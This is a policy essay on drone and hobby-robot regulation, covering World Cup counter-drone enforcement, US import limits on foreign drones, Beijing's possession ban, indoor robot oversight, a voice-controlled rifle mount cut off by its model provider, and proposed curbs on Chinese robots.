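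The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) calls the operation a success and credits it with protecting millions of fans. No drone caused a major incident, but few of the pilots seem to have meant any harm, so there is no way to tell how many incidents the seizures prevented. The seizures were also expensive. The host cities and states received $250 million in federal grants for counter-drone equipment, or about $357,000 for each drone seized, though they can reuse the equipment.

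### New powers for local police

Until December 2025, no state or local police officer could legally bring down a drone. Only a few federal agencies could, and they had little capacity to help. According to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for counter-drone protection 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

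The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed that December, allows trained state and local officers to stop drones. It also raised the penalties. According to DRONELIFE, a first violation near a World Cup site could bring a year in prison, and the act made later violations a felony punishable by up to five years. The interim rules for using the new police powers took effect only on July 1, in the middle of the tournament. Until then, about 60 local officers who had taken a two-week FBI course worked as temporary federal officers. Dallas police could help find a pilot, but federal agents had to seize the drone.

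The best argument for local powers is that a federal team may arrive too late. World Cup officials thought they would have about 90 seconds between detecting a drone and deciding what to do, which is too short to wait for a team from another city. Most drones belong to hobbyists taking pictures, but an officer can't establish in that time whether a particular drone is one of those or part of an attack. In June 2026 prosecutors accused five men of planning to fly drones carrying explosives over a White House event.

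Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes giving police these powers without stronger checks. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (2026), he argues that almost all unauthorized flights come from "clueless and careless" operators, and says people who work in security have told him that talking to the pilot resolves virtually all of them. He also mentions cases in which police falsely accused drone pilots of endangering officers or others because the police didn't like them flying. He writes that the new law doesn't protect journalism, which anyone with a drone can practice.

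Stanley's claim about careless pilots fits what the FBI found in Dallas. His worry about mistakes is also reasonable, because officials have often misjudged what they saw. At a 2025 hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Against Drones* (2026), former security official Jennifer Daskal testified that many of the drones reported over New Jersey in late 2024 were airplanes and helicopters, and others were flying lawfully. She still wanted local police to have the power, but with training, federal oversight and protection for civil liberties.

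The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law treats stopping a drone and punishing its pilot as separate decisions. An officer beside a full stadium should be able to land an unknown drone immediately. Afterward, somebody with more time can decide whether to talk to, fine or prosecute the pilot. A pilot who did nothing wrong should get the drone back quickly and be compensated for any damage.

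Detection equipment also has gaps. Captain Troy Wilson of the Texas Rangers testified at the same hearing that his department's 12 sensors covered 14 percent of the Texas-Mexico border and detected only DJI drones. A smuggler could therefore fly a home-built drone past all of them undetected.

### Import limits on foreign drones

On December 22, 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of equipment it considers a security risk. The FCC authorizes radio equipment before sale, and new models on the list can't get authorization. Hobbyists can keep flying the drones they own, and shops can still sell models that the FCC had already authorized.

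In January the FCC granted exemptions until the start of 2027 to drones on the Defense Department's cleared list and drones with enough American content to count as domestic products. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Regulating Autonomy* describes these exemptions as a way to keep the system working for police, the military and infrastructure companies. They do little for hobbyists, because American manufacturers mostly build for those customers.

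Tariffs followed in August under the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026). The 100 percent rate often mentioned in news reports applies only to docking stations, some components, and drones that have thermal cameras or a maximum take-off weight above 25 kilograms. The rate is 25 percent for other drones and, from February 9, 2027, for a further group of components. An ordinary camera drone with an import value of $400 therefore incurs a duty of $100, on top of any other tariffs.

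The proclamation gives both security and trade reasons. The security reasons are that drones matter in war, the United States depends on foreign parts, and software in some foreign drones sends data to the manufacturer, where another government could get it. The trade reasons include unfair competition and the need to expand American production. The proclamation mentions "security and safety risks" but then describes only the flow of data, and its findings don't include collisions with aircraft or injuries to bystanders.

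The rates follow the same logic. The rate on a small drone from Germany is at most 15 percent if nearly all its critical parts come from approved countries. The rate on a Chinese drone of the same weight is 25 percent, though the two would hit a bystander equally hard. On the day of the proclamation, the Commerce Department also loosened export controls on American drones because it thought the controls were hurting the country's competitiveness, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

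These purposes can still be legitimate. A government may reasonably worry about depending on a rival for a technology that armies use every day, and no safety test or pilot's exam would solve that problem. But critics doubt the motives. In *US' 100% tariffs on imported drones largely targeting China lay its protectionism*, a report in a Chinese state newspaper, Ma (2026) quotes experts who call the policy protectionism. That newspaper has an obvious interest, but an American aviation magazine also raised a possible conflict of interest, because members of the president's family have invested in US drone companies (Daleo (2026), in *100% Drone Tariff Could Force Users to Buy American*).

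Hobbyists will likely face higher prices and fewer new models. Stanley says DJI has about 80 percent of the American market, and he cites an $800 DJI drone whose American equivalent cost three times as much and performed worse. Skydio, Sony and Intel all tried to sell consumer drones and gave up. Stanley accepts that protecting an industry can make sense and that some security concerns could be real, but he fears that only the wealthy, the police and the military will be able to afford drones.

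Repairs may become a problem too. In July 2026 the FCC proposed further restrictions on foreign drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or docking stations, as well as crop sprayers and aircraft of 55 pounds or more. Owners could keep flying, but DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026) warns that fleets would wear out within two or three years as replacements became unavailable. DroneXL discloses that it partners with an advocacy group that DJI sponsors. The AMA asked its members to comment on the proposal, though few of them fly such equipment.

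The restrictions could make hobby flying slightly less safe. If new drones cost more, people will keep old ones longer, including some without Remote ID. Others may build their own, which would lack most of the limits that manufacturers install. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

### Beijing's ban on possession

The city of Beijing went much further, banning drone sales from May 1, 2026 and requiring existing owners to register their drones under their real names. Registered owners could keep their drones under strict conditions, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026). In September the authorities announced that they would end this permission.

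Since November 15, Beijing has banned people from owning or storing drones anywhere in the municipality, which covers about 16,400 square kilometers of city and countryside. People also can't bring drones in, and DIGITIMES's *Beijing municipality bans civilian drones from mid-November* (2026) reports that the ban extends to core components. Owners had to sell their drones or take them elsewhere. Anyone who still has one risks a fine and confiscation, though the city can make exceptions for purposes such as emergency relief, farming and research. No other Chinese city bans ownership, according to TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026).

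The authorities banned drone ownership in Beijing to protect the capital, where China's leaders live and work. The ban followed a crash in June in which a small plane hit the city's tallest skyscraper, killing the pilot and injuring 13 other people (The Straits Times, *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns*, 2026). Because the plane was crewed, the crash shows a weakness in the city's air defenses but is not evidence about hobby drones.

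A possession ban is easier to enforce than limits on flying because officers don't need to catch anybody flying or judge what a pilot intended. But it also covers a careful person filming an empty valley 50 kilometers from the nearest ministry.

It could also damage registration elsewhere. Owners who obeyed the law in May gave the authorities their names, and less than seven months later the same authorities made their drones illegal. Owners who had not registered were harder to find. Hobbyists in other countries who suspect that a registry is the first step toward confiscation now have an example. A legislature that wants robot owners to register should promise in the law not to use the list for confiscation, although a later legislature could repeal that promise.

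### Who would notice a dangerous robot indoors

Drone enforcement is difficult even though drones fly in the open, where police can detect them with radar, radio receivers and cameras. None of these can detect a robot arm in a kitchen. If its owner leaves it unattended at a hot stove, the only witnesses may be family members, who are unlikely to report it.

Random inspections would not solve this. Suppose a million people own robot arms, one in ten lets the arm use the stove unattended for 10 minutes a day, and inspectors visit 10,000 owners' homes at random times. They would visit about 1,000 of the careless owners, but the chance of arriving during the right 10 minutes is 10 in 1,440. The inspections would catch about seven people and greatly intrude on the privacy of 10,000 households.

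Enforcement indoors therefore has to start from an injury, a complaint or a video that the owner posts. Several organizations could act on one:

| Who | How they would learn of a danger | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | A call from a victim or witness | Investigate, take the robot as evidence, arrest someone | Usually need consent, a warrant or an emergency to enter a home |
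| Product-safety agency | Injury reports and its own tests | Seek a recall or stop sales | Has no power over owners |
| Insurer | Application forms and claims | Charge more, require precautions, refuse to renew | Learns little between the application and the claim |
| Online marketplace | Complaints and official notices | Remove a product and contact its buyers | Can't tell what a buyer will build from ordinary parts |
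| Model provider | Requests on its servers and public videos | Warn the user, block requests, close the account | Can't see local models or saved programs |

Police should concentrate on injuries, threats and robots in public places. They use jamming against drones, but it would often fail against robots, because a robot that runs its model on board needs no signal. The simplest alternative is a large stop button on the outside of any robot that walks or drives in public, where a police officer or pedestrian could press it. The button would cost a few dollars. A humanoid would have to sit or kneel before cutting its power.

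For minor violations in public, such as walking a robot without the label proposed earlier, a version of DETER would work well if it applied everywhere and kept the right to appeal. The first penalty could require the user to fix the fault and repeat the stop-button exercise from setup. Fines should start with the second violation. The authority should record how many people reoffend so that it can tell whether the gentle approach worked.

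Product-safety agencies are better placed to deal with a fault that many robots share. One recall can fix thousands of robots, including those whose owners wouldn't answer a letter about their own conduct. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs a public website, SaferProducts.gov, where consumers and doctors can report dangerous products. Adding a question about whether an AI model was controlling the product would be cheap and would start to fill the gap in the injury records.

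Insurers can influence behavior without entering the house. A home insurer could offer a discount for a robot arm with a speed limit that downloaded software can't remove, or charge more if the owner cooks with it. But if the insurer refuses to pay whenever an owner breaks a condition, a burned guest may get nothing. The AMA's form for beginners has this flaw. It would be fairer for the insurer to pay the guest and then recover part of the money from the owner.

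Marketplaces can remove a dangerous kit from sale in a day, long before a court could. EU law requires them to take down a dangerous product within two working days of an authority's order. Under Beijing's drone ban, online platforms can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, according to Radar Digital's *Beijing bans drone possession and restricts online sales* (2026). Removing listings works for a complete robot with a known defect, but not for ordinary servos and cameras.

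### The voice-controlled gun mount

The best-known case of enforcement by a model provider involved a hobbyist. In January 2025, videos spread online of a motorized mount that aimed and fired a rifle, apparently loaded with blanks. When its builder, who posts as STS 3D, told the mount that they were under attack from the front left and front right, it swung in those directions and fired. OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets a program hold a spoken conversation with one of the company's models, turned the builder's words into instructions for the motors.

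OpenAI cut off the builder's access. It told reporters that it had identified the violation and told the builder to stop before they asked about it. The company's policies prohibited using its services to develop weapons or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety.

A government agency couldn't easily have acted as fast as OpenAI, which didn't need a warrant, a victim or a new law because the builder had accepted its terms. But the case was unusually easy to judge, since the builder had published videos of a chatbot controlling a rifle. OpenAI didn't explain how it found the violation. The requests alone might have looked harmless, because an instruction to turn 30 degrees left is the same for a rifle and a camera.

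The company removed only the mount's ability to understand speech, which free programs could already supply. The builder still had the rifle, the motors and the control program.

Someone who builds the same mount around an open-weight model has no account for a provider to close, and the model's developer never receives the requests. If a video reveals the mount, the developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working. Some open-weight licenses forbid use in weapons, and a developer could sue over a breach, but it would have to find the person and spend months in court. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, seven months after the gun mount, and it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Even with a hosted model, closing the account can't stop a mount that runs on a program the model has already written.

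Provider enforcement is still useful because it stops people who don't want the trouble of switching and makes others think about what they are building. Providers should warn users before closing an account unless the danger is serious, and let them appeal, since a student who is only simulating a robot may be flagged too. Robot makers also have to plan for a sudden cutoff. If the model stops responding while an arm is holding a pan of hot oil, the arm should lower the pan slowly onto the nearest clear surface rather than let go.

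A law about gun mounts would be more reliable than any rule about the AI models controlling them. A state could ban private owners from attaching a firearm to a machine that aims or fires it by motor, with exceptions for licensed testing. The ban would apply whether the machine was controlled by a hosted model, a downloaded one or a simple motion sensor, and a police officer could recognize a violation by sight.

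### Proposals to restrict Chinese-made robots

American politicians have begun to treat Chinese robots much as they treated Chinese drones. In May 2025, members of the House committee on competition with China asked the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the FCC to look into Unitree. That September, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery under the law later used to impose the drone tariffs. A bipartisan bill from March 2026, the American Security Robotics Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other rival countries.

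A ban on federal purchases would not affect hobbyists directly, but restrictions on Chinese drones also began with government buyers and reached ordinary shops a few years later. Applying the drone tariffs to robots would make them much more expensive. If the import value of Unitree's $4,900 R1 AIR equaled its price, a 25 percent duty would add $1,225 and a 100 percent duty would double the cost.

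The security case is stronger for robots than for a small arm or a toy drone, because researchers have found real flaws in robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots that let someone nearby take complete control, and an infected robot could infect others. Such a flaw is also a safety problem, since a stranger who takes over a 27-kilogram humanoid in a family's living room can walk it into a child as well as film the family.

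Even so, the country of origin is a poor guide to this danger. An American robot with the same Bluetooth flaw would be just as easy to hijack, and a robot with no network connection would be harder to hijack even if it were made in China. A rule meant to protect households should require secure updates and independent security tests from every manufacturer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates but lets the makers of most products assess their own compliance. If the government also wants to reduce dependence on China or help American companies, it should do so in a separate measure that people can judge on its own terms.

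If regulators copied the drone policy, its restrictions on parts would do the most needless damage. The servos in most SO-101 arms come from Feetech, a company in Shenzhen. They receive position commands over a cable and have no radio, camera or internet connection, so they can't send anybody's data abroad. A ban on foreign "critical components" as broad as the FCC's could still cover them and make the cheapest way to learn robotics much more expensive.

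The US rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars is a better model. It restricts software that connects a car to the outside world or drives it automatically, starting with the 2027 model year, and gives manufacturers until 2030 to replace the connectivity hardware. It doesn't cover seats, brakes or most other parts. A similar rule for robots would cover the radio, the update system and any service that receives camera images, but exempt motors, frames and gears. It could also let a company comply by selling a robot that works fully offline, which would give hobbyists more control over it, wherever it came from.
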